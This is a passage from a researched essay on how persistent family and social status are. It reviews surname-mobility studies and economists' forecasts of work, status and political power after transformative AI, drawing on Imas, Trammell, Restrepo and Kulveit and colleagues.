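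Ordinary studies, which compare parents with their own children, put the figure for England at 0.3 to 0.5. Clark's explanation is that every family has an underlying social status, and that education or income is only a rough sign of it. Luck also plays a part, as when a capable child fails an exam. If luck accounts for 40% of the variation in education and b is 0.75, the correlation between parents' and children's education will be only 0.45 (60% of 0.75). Averaging over many people with the same surname removes most of the effect of luck.

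Clark later called 0.75 a "universal constant" from which deviations are rare, but even the English figures for elite surnames range from 0.68 for the most common to 0.79 for some of the rarer ones. The figure for low-status surnames is 0.64, so poor families rose faster than rich ones fell.

With b at 0.75, an advantage halves in about 72 years, so these figures don't show that elites are permanent, as people often assume. If underlying status follows a bell curve, about a third of the children of families in the top 1% would also be in the top 1%. The share would fall to about 4% after five generations and 1.5% after ten. Nearly all the descendants would have left the top by then, though their ancestry would still give them better odds of being there than other people. With b at 0.4, the advantage would have almost disappeared after five generations.

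Clark once read similar evidence in the opposite way. An earlier surname study, *Was There Ever a Ruling Class?*, concluded that England between 1250 and 1860 had no persistent social classes and was "a world of complete equal opportunity". The readings may differ because Clark first stressed that elite surnames do become ordinary, and later that this takes centuries.

The persistence of family status does not follow the Lindy rule. Clark and Cummins find that a surname group's prospects depend only on its present status, not on how long the group has held that status. Three centuries of wealth are some evidence that a family's position does not rest on luck, but the length of time does not itself make the position more secure.

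### Do surnames measure families or groups?

Torche and Corvalan (2016) object in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* that surname averages describe groups, whose status can persist for reasons unrelated to what parents pass on. Clark's American elite included people of Jewish and Japanese descent, and his low-status groups included Native Americans and Black Americans whose ancestors arrived before the Civil War. If employers discriminate against a group in every generation, its average income will stay low however quickly individuals move up or down within it.

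The parent-child correlation for a whole population is a weighted average of persistence within groups and persistence between them. Suppose 90% of the variation in parents' income lies within groups, where persistence is 0.4, and 10% lies between groups, where it is 0.8. Overall persistence is then 0.44. Someone who looked only at group averages would report 0.8, which is correct for the groups but nearly double the figure for the whole population.

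Estimates of mobility also depend on how researchers draw their samples. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler, 2026) compared the occupations of American men in 1940 with those of their fathers in 1920. The direct father–son figure was 0.39, where a higher figure means less mobility. It rose to 0.59 with surname averages from the full 1920 census, and fell to 0.29 with averages from a separate 5% sample that left out most of the men's own fathers.

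Del Pizzo and colleagues still see value in surname evidence, however. They argue that parents pass on many traits at different rates. A trait passed on at a rate of one fifth almost disappears after three generations, while one passed on at four fifths takes about twenty. People who share a surname are mostly distant relatives, so they mainly share traits that fade slowly, such as region and, in America, race. Family resemblance therefore fades quickly at first and more slowly later, as Ord's mixture of isotopes does.

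Clark's main reply has been to compare actual relatives instead of relying on surname averages. *The inheritance of social status* (Clark, 2023) uses family trees covering 422,374 people in England from 1600 to 2022. Among men born between 1780 and 1859, the correlation in occupational status was 0.58 for brothers, 0.43 for cousins, 0.27 for second cousins and 0.07 for fourth cousins. Across nine measures of status, each further step along the family tree reduced the correlation to about 79% of its previous value, and Clark found no sign that this rate had changed over time.

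These are individuals, so the objection about group averages has much less force. Santavirta and Stuhler are critical of many surname studies, but in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (2024) they say that work linking distant relatives directly has largely confirmed that parent–child figures understate persistence.

The evidence for Clark's claim that mobility has not increased is weaker. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* and found that the correlations between parents and children generally fell over time. In Clark's own marriage records, the correlation between a groom's occupational status and his father's also fell, from 0.63 in 1837–59 to 0.50 in 1900–40 and 0.34 in 1980–2021. The occupational scale changes at 1940, but much of the fall came before then.

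Both findings can be true because they measure different things. The 79% describes how fast resemblance fades between near and distant relatives, while the marriage records describe how closely sons resemble their fathers. In Clark's model, a man's job has become a poorer sign of his underlying status. But nobody observes underlying status, and most people who ask about social mobility want to know about jobs, homes and incomes. England has become more mobile by those measures.

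Clark also argues that the pattern fits what we would expect if status were largely genetic and people married others of similar status, but concedes that the data cannot prove it. Benning and colleagues point out that money passes down family trees too. They found a correlation of 0.91 between how similar two relatives' fathers were in wealth and how similar the relatives were in occupational status. Family trees alone cannot separate the effects of genes from those of wealth, schooling or connections. This matters for forecasting because a change in inheritance law could weaken one of these influences without affecting another.

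### Florence after six centuries, China after two revolutions

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched people in Florence's 1427 records with Florentine taxpayers of 2011 who had the same surnames. They found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that if people with one surname earned ten times as much as people with another in 1427, their namesakes today would earn about 10% more. The link was stronger for wealth. VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?* adds that people were more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if those with their surname had often been in the same profession in 1427.

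An effect of 0.04 is tiny for any individual but surprisingly large after nearly twenty generations. Even if families kept 75% of their advantage each generation, as Clark estimates, less than half a percent of it should remain. Barone and Mocetti suggest that the effect lasted because there was very little mobility before industrialisation. Matching families by surname may also contribute, since a shared surname does not prove descent and the data omit families who died out or left Florence. If unsuccessful families were more likely to leave, those who stayed would make Florentine families look more secure than they were.

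China provides a harsher test, because its government set out to destroy the old elite. Land reform around 1950 took the landlords' property, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 shut schools and universities and persecuted people from elite families. The economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues found in *Persistence Through Revolutions* (2020) that these campaigns left the elite's children with little or no advantage in schooling or income. The grandchildren, however, earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues found evidence that the families had passed on skills and values and that their kin networks had survived.

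This persistence is impressive but limited. Earning 16% more than other people does not put someone in a ruling class, and most of the people who governed China after 1949 were not the old landlords. The comparison also omits those who were killed or fled abroad. The grandchildren did well after China had reopened its universities and allowed private business again. Whatever their grandparents had passed on gave little advantage while the state rewarded neither education nor enterprise.

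### What has earned people status

The desire for status seems to have persisted, but the ways of gaining it have changed greatly. In England after 1066, the highest-ranking families were mostly Norman, Breton and Flemish landholders who gained their position through conquest. In the Middle Ages, piety could bring a person as much status as land. Simeon Stylites, a fifth-century Syrian monk, lived on a pillar for more than thirty years, and crowds of pilgrims and emperors sought his advice.

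Some routes to status closed within a lifetime. Japan's samurai had been a privileged warrior class for centuries when the government ended their stipends and banned them from wearing swords in 1876. Passing the imperial examinations was the most respected achievement open to a Chinese man for most of a thousand years, until the government abolished them in 1905. Half a century later, it was dangerous in China to be descended from a landlord, which had once been an advantage.

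Clark's data show the same thing less directly, because no single measure of status works for the whole period. Being able to sign a marriage register set people apart in 1800, when half the population was illiterate, but not once nearly everyone could do it. For people living in this century, Clark uses home value, neighbourhood and whether they are company directors.

The sources of prestige are changing among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, men gain prestige through leadership, oratory and hunting, and now also through skills that help them earn money and get by in town.

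One explanation for both the change and the continuity is that people respect those who can do something for them. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020), a study of many countries, found that people gave status mainly to those who seemed able to provide benefits. Once this was taken into account, the ability to harm others added little or nothing. The skills that earn respect therefore change with the work that needs doing, from hunting in a forest camp to accounting in a town. This doesn't explain the rank of the Norman lords, whom the English obeyed because they had castles and soldiers. Rank that rests on force needs a separate explanation and might end for different reasons.

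### Which claim has the best support?

The desire for status has the strongest evidence behind it. It appears in surveys from every region, in experiments, and among foragers who work to restrain it. Nobody can date it, but it probably predates farming, since it is found both among people who farm and among people who never have. Almost any behaviour, including modesty, can be redescribed as a bid for status, so the claim risks being impossible to refute. Researchers would have evidence against it if they found a community where losing others' respect made no lasting difference to people's happiness or behaviour, or if the effects of status disappeared once they measured acceptance better. A decline in titles, luxury goods or ambition at work would not be enough, since people might be seeking respect in some other way.

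The claim about ranks is true only in its weak form, that some people in every society are respected more than others, to which there is no known exception. The strong form, that every society has recognised positions of authority, is false. It is safe to say that some societies will still have formal ranks in 50 years, since the Pareto formula with α = 1 gives a pattern at least 6,000 years old a 99% chance of lasting that long. But as with the descriptions of work discussed earlier, we can't infer from that figure whether a particular country will keep its ranks or who will hold them.

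The claim about families has the best data but, as usually stated, the least support. Descent from an elite seems to improve a person's chances for several generations, sometimes even after a revolution. To overturn that finding, researchers would have to show that second and third cousins are no more alike in status than strangers from the same region and ethnic group. But the evidence already counts against the claim that elite families stay near the top. Even at Clark's rate of persistence, about 96% of the descendants of today's top 1% will be outside the top 1% in five generations.

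## Forecasts that status will shape life after AI

Several economists and writers expect people to keep competing for status once machines can do most of their work, and they base forecasts of what life will be like on this. The desire for status is the best-supported part of these forecasts. But each forecast also depends on claims about what people will compete over and with whom, which have much less evidence behind them.

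### Imas and the relational sector

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues that if machines could make almost everything cheaply, people would still pay each other for goods and services they value partly because a human provides them. Imas calls this the *relational sector*. It covers nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and handmade clothes.

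The argument starts with automation raising real incomes by making standard goods cheaper. People then buy different things rather than just more of the same. When food became cheaper, people could eat only so much, so they spent their savings on other things, and workers left farming to provide them. Imas cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

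Imas then asks what richer people will want, which is where status comes in. People can get enough bread, but the wish to have what others want and can't get is harder to satisfy because it depends on comparison. Human work can supply this exclusivity, since a tailor can make only so many suits, whereas anything AI makes seems easy to copy. Spending therefore moves towards the relational sector. Automating that sector would remove part of what customers pay for, so it stays expensive compared with machine-made goods and takes a growing share of spending and jobs.

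Imas predicts only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not that workers will keep their present share of national income. Imas is more worried about developing countries, many of which rely on making standard goods for rich ones. The argument depends on ordinary households receiving some of the gains from AI, and one reader of the essay doubted that they would in the United States.

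Imas's evidence from today's economy is suggestive at best. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. But these figures don't show how much of the extra spending is for human contact, because a restaurant bill also pays for food and a good location, and college fees also pay for a degree that employers recognise.

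### What people pay when the money is real

In an experiment reported in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) showed 118 people a custom T-shirt in groups of four, six or eight. Each person wrote down the most they would pay, and a random draw then set the price, so nobody could gain by understating. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude one, two or three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some could not, although the shirt was the same and there were enough for everyone still allowed to buy.

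They then auctioned one shirt in each group, with 274 participants in all. Excluding people at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, even though the remaining bidders faced less competition. The effect was much weaker when the experimenters excluded whoever had wanted the shirt least. This fits their theory that buyers enjoy owning something that a person who wanted it more could not get. If exclusion had only made the shirt seem rare or valuable, it should have mattered less who was excluded.

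These results support the idea that people value exclusivity, but they don't show that human labour will benefit from it, since nobody cared who had made the shirt. The same motive could lead rich people to bid for beachfront land or old paintings, which employ hardly anyone.

Imas ran a further experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. A print that people believed to be the only copy was worth 44% more than one of many if a human had made it, but only 21% more if AI had. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026 (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*), Imas described a comparison between one copy and 500, and said the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. The two accounts differ on AI prints, but in both, exclusivity adds more value to human work than to AI work.

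In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no such advantage in a market for computer games. Their 1,025 participants included amateur designers, professionals from creative industries, and buyers. Each designer started with a plain game, such as one with falling blocks, and tried to improve it by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For comparison, an AI came up with its own improvements and sent them to the same coding agent in a single message, without testing the result. Buyers then stated how much, up to a dollar, they would pay to play the improved game instead of the plain one.

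In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In a later study with new buyers, the professionals also did worse than the AI. Both groups of designers had expected to beat the AI, the professionals by 17 cents. The AI's lead barely changed when buyers were told who had designed each game, going from 6.8 cents to 6.0 cents.

This result counts against the idea that a "made by humans" label will protect creative jobs in general. It is weaker evidence against Imas's theory than it first appears, because the games were not exclusive, people played them for about a minute, and AI had written the code for all of them. Conlon and Schwardmann question how far the result applies to markets with superstars, such as music, and suggest that buyers might care more about a maker they knew.

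People's stated preference for human work is a poor guide to what they will pay for it. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people liked the same painting or piece of music less after learning that a machine had made it. But in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work and let them pay to finish it. Participants' choices did not match the stated preference. Almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story, but Abel and Johnson warn that such professed biases may not predict what people pay.

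Sales figures look better for human makers. Fortune (2026) reports that AI generated one in six of the 3D models that sellers uploaded to the marketplace CGTrader, but that these brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. OnlyFans, where subscribers pay human performers for mostly adult content, took $7.22 billion in 2024, according to *The OnlyFans Economy*, although AI can generate explicit images cheaply. These figures don't establish that buyers prefer humans as such, because the AI-generated 3D models may have been worse, and AI was a weaker competitor to OnlyFans in 2024 than it is now.

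None of these experiments involved a nurse, a teacher or a therapist, although such jobs make up much of the relational sector as Imas describes it. On the podcast, Imas says the necessary data do not exist. Researchers would have to ask people, service by service, how much more they would pay to keep a human doing a task that a machine could do.

### Could human services stay a large share of the economy?

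Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, takes Imas's idea seriously but expects it to fail in the long run. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which Trammell wrote, begins with a formula that favours human work. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods each person has and L the quantity of human services. A person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

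Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services can provide only one. The quantity of human services (L) is limited by the number of people, while the quantity of machine-made goods (K) can keep growing, and each further machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the buyer, human services account for 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. Even a mild preference for human services could therefore lead them to make up almost the whole economy.

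Trammell thinks the formula fails because it assumes a fixed range of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend nearly all the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on singers, because people invented cars, smartphones and other goods that no number of horses could replace. If AI keeps inventing things that people want more of, the share of spending that goes to human services may never rise.

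Competition from new products also weakens the advantage of being unique. Only the Coca-Cola Company can make Coca-Cola, but the original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, as rivals invented other drinks. Time also limits demand for human performances. A rich person who could spend the evening on astonishing machine-made entertainment might decline a mediocre concert even if it were free.

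On the podcast, Imas replies that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. A doctor may leave the paperwork and diagnosis to AI but still break the news and comfort the patient. If patients will pay more for that, the job belongs to the relational sector. Imas also distinguishes people from horses, which farmers replaced because they cared only about the ploughing. But Imas accepts that the human share could fall towards zero if new machine-made goods appear fast enough.

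The historical record doesn't settle this. Trammell is right that a thousand years of economic growth did little for singers. Teaching and nursing have meanwhile become large industries, but until now nobody could buy a machine that taught or nursed as well as a person. We therefore can't tell from the growth of these industries whether people wanted a human or just had no alternative.

*What will remain for people to do*, a paper for Columbia's Knight Institute, adds that some tasks may stay with humans because people think it is morally right for a human to make the judgement. Judging court cases and serving on juries are plausible examples. Trammell expects such restrictions to be temporary, since political systems run by AI may become more efficient and outcompete the rest.

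They also disagree about which preferences will spread. Imas suggests that people who like human company will have more children than people content with AI, so that preference might strengthen. Patel points out that the richest people keep most of their wealth in companies instead of spending it on personal services. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and eventually own most of it. Imas answers that if capital becomes plentiful enough, its returns will fall and its owners will have more reason to spend.

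The desire for status may last for thousands of years without keeping anyone in work. In the Forethought essay, Trammell notes that the rich can compete by hiring tailors and chefs, but also by founding rocket companies or owning more than each other. Once machines can build rockets without human help, competing to build them could consume enormous resources and employ nobody.

### Courtiers, society ladies and the West End

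Clara Collier accepts that relationships may become the centre of life after work, but dislikes the prospect. In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Collier looks for past societies in which people did not get their standing from a job.

The first is Versailles under Louis XIV, as the duc de Saint-Simon described it in his memoirs. Saint-Simon was rich enough not to need work and lived at the most brilliant court in Europe. He spent much of his life in disputes over rank, such as whether certain magistrates could keep their hats on in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. Catherine the Great was far more open-minded, but her memoirs of the Russian court show the same constant gossip and manoeuvring for favour.

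Collier's second case comes from *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), Susan Ostrander's study of wealthy women in a Midwestern city. Only one of them had a job. They spent most of their time on the boards of operas, hospitals and charities, raising money from people they already knew. Few seemed to care whether this achieved much. One spoke of "that illusion of being useful". They belonged to the same clubs and made sure their children married suitable people.

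The third group was the poor Italian Americans of Boston's West End, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958. They worked only as much as they needed to, spent their evenings with the same relatives and childhood friends, and admired good talkers more than people with good jobs. They also bullied boys who did too well at school and distrusted anyone who tried to lead. That distrust was one reason they failed to organise when the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood.

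Collier concludes that people can live meaningful lives without work, but that "when humans get relational, we get clannish." People whose standing depends on belonging to a group have a reason to police who else belongs and how they behave. A job lets people earn respect from strangers for what they can do. Collier thinks this is partly why about 85% of Americans say they are satisfied with their jobs, even though many of those jobs are ordinary.

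The cases don't isolate the effect of not working. Louis XIV controlled offices and pensions, so his courtiers had practical reasons to watch each other. The West Enders had jobs, and Gans thought their distrust of outsiders was largely a sensible response to poverty and bad treatment. Ambitious residents had often moved away before he arrived, which would make those who remained look more conformist. Collier also notes that Ostrander's women were much nicer than anyone at Versailles, and attributes this partly to the commercial society around them. Retired people would be a useful further test, because there are millions of them and they come from every class.

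Even so, Collier identifies a gap in the more cheerful forecasts, such as Imas's, in which a future therapist or tailor could still earn respect through skill. If relational jobs instead went mainly to people with the right friends, people would want status just as much, but society would be much less open.

### Cowen: new institutions, older sources of status

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) says he expects people to have to rebuild every human institution, which conflicts with the Lindy rule. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly everything people can.) He compares the rebuilding to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one until philosophers disagreed over whether it was the same ship. The United States took about 40 years to make good use of electricity, and Cowen thinks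 AI will take less time, but much more than a year or two.

Cowen expects some older sources of status to recover as institutions change. If AI knows more than any professor, people will get less respect for knowledge and more for charisma, looks and physical presence. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, Cowen has acted on this by writing less and making about two and a half times as many personal appearances. He also expects universities to lose standing and thinkers to depend again on companies, religious bodies, rich patrons and spouses, as most philosophers did before the modern university.

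On this view, religion would flourish while its officials lost authority. Believers can already ask an AI about scripture instead of a priest or rabbi, and if even 2% of people used AI to write their own sacred texts, there would be a great many new ones.

Cowen's pattern is plausible, since patronage and charisma depend less on scarce knowledge than a professor's reputation does. But the evidence in the talk is mostly personal observation, and the forecast has no threshold for checking it. For example, a university that replaced its lectures and examinations with AI tutors but kept its name and sports teams could count as either rebuilt or surviving. Cowen's own experience also has another explanation, since audiences want to see Cowen in person partly because of the books, and an unknown speaker with equal charm might not fill the room.

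### Barnett's objections

Imas, Collier and Cowen all assume that people will mainly seek respect from other people. Matthew Barnett raises two objections to this assumption in his post *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI*.

The first is that AIs may become members of human social life. Barnett expects them to have good memories, humour and patience, and perhaps bodies, and so to make better friends and partners than people do. Barnett answers the common objection that friendship with a machine could never feel real by asking people to imagine discovering that their closest friend had been a robot all along. Barnett thinks most would be confused but would not suddenly stop caring. AIs might eventually make up most of a person's social circle, including both friends and rivals.

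The second is that people may alter their own minds. They might start with genetic changes or brain implants, and later run copies of their minds on computers, enlarge them, and add abilities that no human has had. Barnett finds it absurd to think such beings would still care mainly about their status among ordinary humans.

Commenters on Barnett's post gave several replies to the first objection. The most promising is that contests have rules about who can enter. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, did not gain high status by winning, and athletes caught taking drugs lose status. People would probably consider being an AI an unfair advantage and bar AIs from competing. Another commenter said that humans playing against AIs would be like toddlers playing basketball against professionals, which would not be a real contest.

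Others doubted friendships with AI, because an AI that a company has trained to please its users may lack a life of its own, and its owner could change its character overnight. Barnett answers that if customers want more independent companions, companies will try to build them. One commenter thought that people who felt loved by an AI would care less about status, as devoted parents sometimes do. Another expected a significant number of people to feel insecure whatever happened.

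The reply about contests does little to answer Barnett's second objection. Sports officials already decide which drugs and equipment to allow, and could make similar rules about brain implants. But those rules would matter only if people with altered brains still wanted to compete. The desire for status may depend on having an unaltered human brain, since all the evidence for that desire comes from people who have one. Some people might alter their brains to compete harder, as one commenter predicted, but we can't infer from the age of the desire whether people would keep it once they could remove it.

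### Chess since Deep Blue

Chess is a good test of whether people can keep machines out of a contest and still care who wins. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and about a decade later programs on ordinary computers could beat any human.

People kept playing chess. Chess.com had about 100 million registered accounts at the end of 2022 and more than 200 million in 2025, though there are far fewer regular players, since an account may belong to someone who played once. Computers probably helped by giving people opponents and lessons at any hour, but the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 television drama about a chess prodigy, also brought in many beginners.

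The human world chess title still matters too. In late November 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju of India began defending it in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026) calls it the game's most coveted title. ChessBase's *World-сlass commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) reports that the official broadcast uses AI to predict moves and estimate each player's chance of winning. Former elite players, however, provide the commentary. Trammell, who is sceptical about human services in general, grants that people spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch bots.

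The growth in players has not made the championship more lucrative. The players in the 2024 title match shared $2.5 million, while Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, equivalent to more than $6 million today. The 1990 match had the appeal of a famous rivalry, so the comparison does not show that computers reduced the prizes.

Keeping machines out of human chess takes constant effort, because anyone with a phone can now get better moves than the world champion's. In 2019, officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis after he had used a phone in a toilet. Chess.com estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14% of its players had ever cheated, which could still mean nearly 140,000 accounts in every 100 million. Organisers search players and delay broadcasts, and websites compare players' moves with a computer's.

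Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, shows what can happen when such a ban is dropped. Its international federation lets players consult computers, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Over-the-board chess has kept its interest partly because its organisers enforce the ban.

All this supports the commenters' reply, at least for contests, because fans want to know which person plays best, and a stronger machine can't show them that. Most work is different, because someone who needs a tax return or a bridge usually wants it to be correct and cheap, and an employer gains nothing by banning the better worker. The buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market behaved this way even with games, which they bought for fun. Very few chess players make a living from the game, so chess shows that people will compete without being paid, but it is weak evidence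 about whether they will have jobs.

### AI companions

No governing body can ban AI from friendship the way a federation can ban machines from its competitions. Anyone who prefers to spend an evening with an AI can do so in private, and friends who disapprove can't stop them.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed about 1,000 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. Around a third of users found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to real friends. But 80% of users spent more time with their friends, so for most of them the AI had not replaced a friend.

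In a 2025 experiment, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less with other people. The researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so heavy use may have led people to socialise less, or lonely people may have used it more.

These figures are better evidence for the first part of Barnett's prediction, that people will treat AIs as company, than for the second, that AIs will become peers. A teenager may enjoy a chatbot's praise and still care far more about what classmates think. This may be partly because a classmate's admiration is hard to get, while a companion app offers the same warmth to every user. Barnett's prediction would have stronger support if people felt ashamed when an AI thought badly of them, or gave up a human friend's respect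 to keep an AI's.

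## What transformative AI would change beneath old institutions

Most old institutions have lasted because of conditions that nobody has to enforce, unlike the rule that keeps machines out of human chess tournaments. Arguments about transformative AI repeatedly mention four of these conditions: production needs human labour; rulers and owners need other people's cooperation; nobody is so much more capable than everyone else that they can reshape other people's preferences at will; and work that took effort is usually better than work that took none. All four held throughout the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so an institution that survived both has never had to manage without them.

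### Production without workers

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) uses an economic model to work out what people would earn if computers could do every kind of work. Restrepo assumes that AI improves until it can do any job with a finite amount of *compute*, or processing power, and that total compute keeps growing without limit.

The model has two kinds of work. A growing economy needs more and more *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps judging court cases, is valuable, but the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it.

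Computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work. For example, if computers grew all the food and people made all the deliveries, more compute would produce more food without adding people to deliver it. The price of a delivery would rise until it paid to use computers for deliveries too.

From then on, human work is worth the compute it saves. If it would take ten units of compute to replace a driver, the driver earns the value of ten units. When all work is of the bottleneck kind, total output is

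A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit. Workers' share of income is therefore H/(Q + H). Suppose H is 100. Workers receive half of all income when Q is also 100, a tenth when Q is 900, and a hundredth when Q is 9,900. Their total pay is the same in all three cases. Their share falls towards zero because the income of whoever owns the compute keeps growing.

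Supplementary work is no exception to this. People may keep doing it without competition from computers, but only because replacing them would cost more in compute than they earn. If their pay rose above that cost, someone would automate the work.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, a few could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and so raise total output. That cannot happen if the economy is already efficient, as the model assumes. But the argument covers only total pay, so some workers could still lose a great deal. It also fails if people in the AI-free zone have to compete with AI companies for land or energy, although Restrepo expects AI to make both more plentiful.

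The assumption that computers can do any job is most doubtful where customers want a person. Restrepo answers that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. An AI therapist might know its patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour. That would satisfy patients who want what a good therapist provides, but no amount of compute would satisfy patients who specifically want a human. Imas's relational sector depends on many customers having that preference.

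The model does not include a date for these changes. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate to put the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and puts that of one human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If an AI needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's job, workers would still receive nearly all income today, even if AI could already do everything. At the pace of growth between 2007 and 2023, computers would take two to four decades to catch up. But an AI may need far less compute than a brain, and the change could then come much sooner.

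Employment figures show little sign of such change so far. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises the evidence that the journalist Derek Thompson gave in May 2026. Economic growth in the United States was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

These figures are good evidence that mass unemployment had not arrived by then, but they do not count against Restrepo's forecast. If a shortage of compute limits automation, total wages in the model rise throughout the transition. If the software limits it, workers whose skills AI still lacks can earn a large premium, which disappears when AI learns the last task only they could do. Their pay may be at its highest just before it falls. The number of horses working in English transport likewise kept growing for decades after the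 first railways.

Labour's share of income would be a better early sign than unemployment. It has stayed at around 60% in the United States for more than a century (Kulveit, Douglas et al., *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

### Rulers and owners who can manage alone

Even if wages held up, people would lose bargaining power once those who pay and govern them could do without them.

Money alone often fails to get results today, because whoever has it must still find talented people and persuade them to help. In 1903 the American scientist Samuel Langley, who had a large government grant, failed to get a piloted aircraft into the air. Nine days after his last attempt, the Wright brothers flew one paid for with the profits of their bicycle shop. If Langley could have bought a thousand copies of the best engineer alive, the brothers' talent would have counted for much less. If AI made it possible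 to buy talent this way, people with ability but no money would lose their main way of displacing those at the top. But if AI were cheap enough for everyone to afford the same thousand engineers, a newcomer with a good idea might do better than before.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems could not run without people's work. AI directly threatens that dependence on human work. Losing it would also weaken people's ability to steer these systems, since strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the workers.

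A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their citizens. A government that could tax AI companies and deploy AI soldiers would gain less from providing schools or rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which is funded by oil or similar income and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

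Paying everyone an income from AI profits would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would make the political problem worse. Taxpayers have some influence over a government that needs their money. If people lived on government payments instead, they would lose that influence and the government would gain power over them.

As with older patterns, we can look at places that have already lost part of the supporting condition. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took away anyone's vote as a result. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet elected governments usually treat them generously. Norway has sold oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed many countries over long periods and found that relying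 more on oil did not generally make them less democratic, although other researchers dispute this for the years since the 1970s.

These cases are only partly reassuring. The armies that replaced conscripts with volunteers still needed people, most pensioners have relatives who work, and Norway was an established democracy before it found oil. No government has yet been able to do without workers, soldiers and taxpayers at the same time.

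Elections may depend more on a government's need for soldiers and police than on its need for taxpayers, because a government that loses and refuses to leave has to find people to enforce its orders. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989 partly because the officer in charge of one crossing, faced with a growing crowd, let people through without his superiors' permission. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated forces would remove this discretion and that AI surveillance could stop such a crowd from forming.

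*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. People who saw their influence slipping might use what remained to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, since a company or country that held back would fall behind rivals that did not. Both could be right at different times, because voters can restrain AI more easily while governments still depend on them.

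Economic models usually leave these questions out. Restrepo's conclusion that society gets richer depends on people owning the compute and keeping the income from it. Ownership is secure only as long as a state is willing and able to enforce it, and an AI that acts for itself might also come to own things. A forecast that needs many such assumptions is less likely to hold than any one of them. If ten independent assumptions each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.6%.

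### Whose preferences?

Forecasts of life after AI often start from what people want and infer what they will do. This is reasonable as long as people's wants are fairly stable. Advertisers and preachers change some wants, but adults are similar enough in ability that nobody can change everyone else's wants at will.

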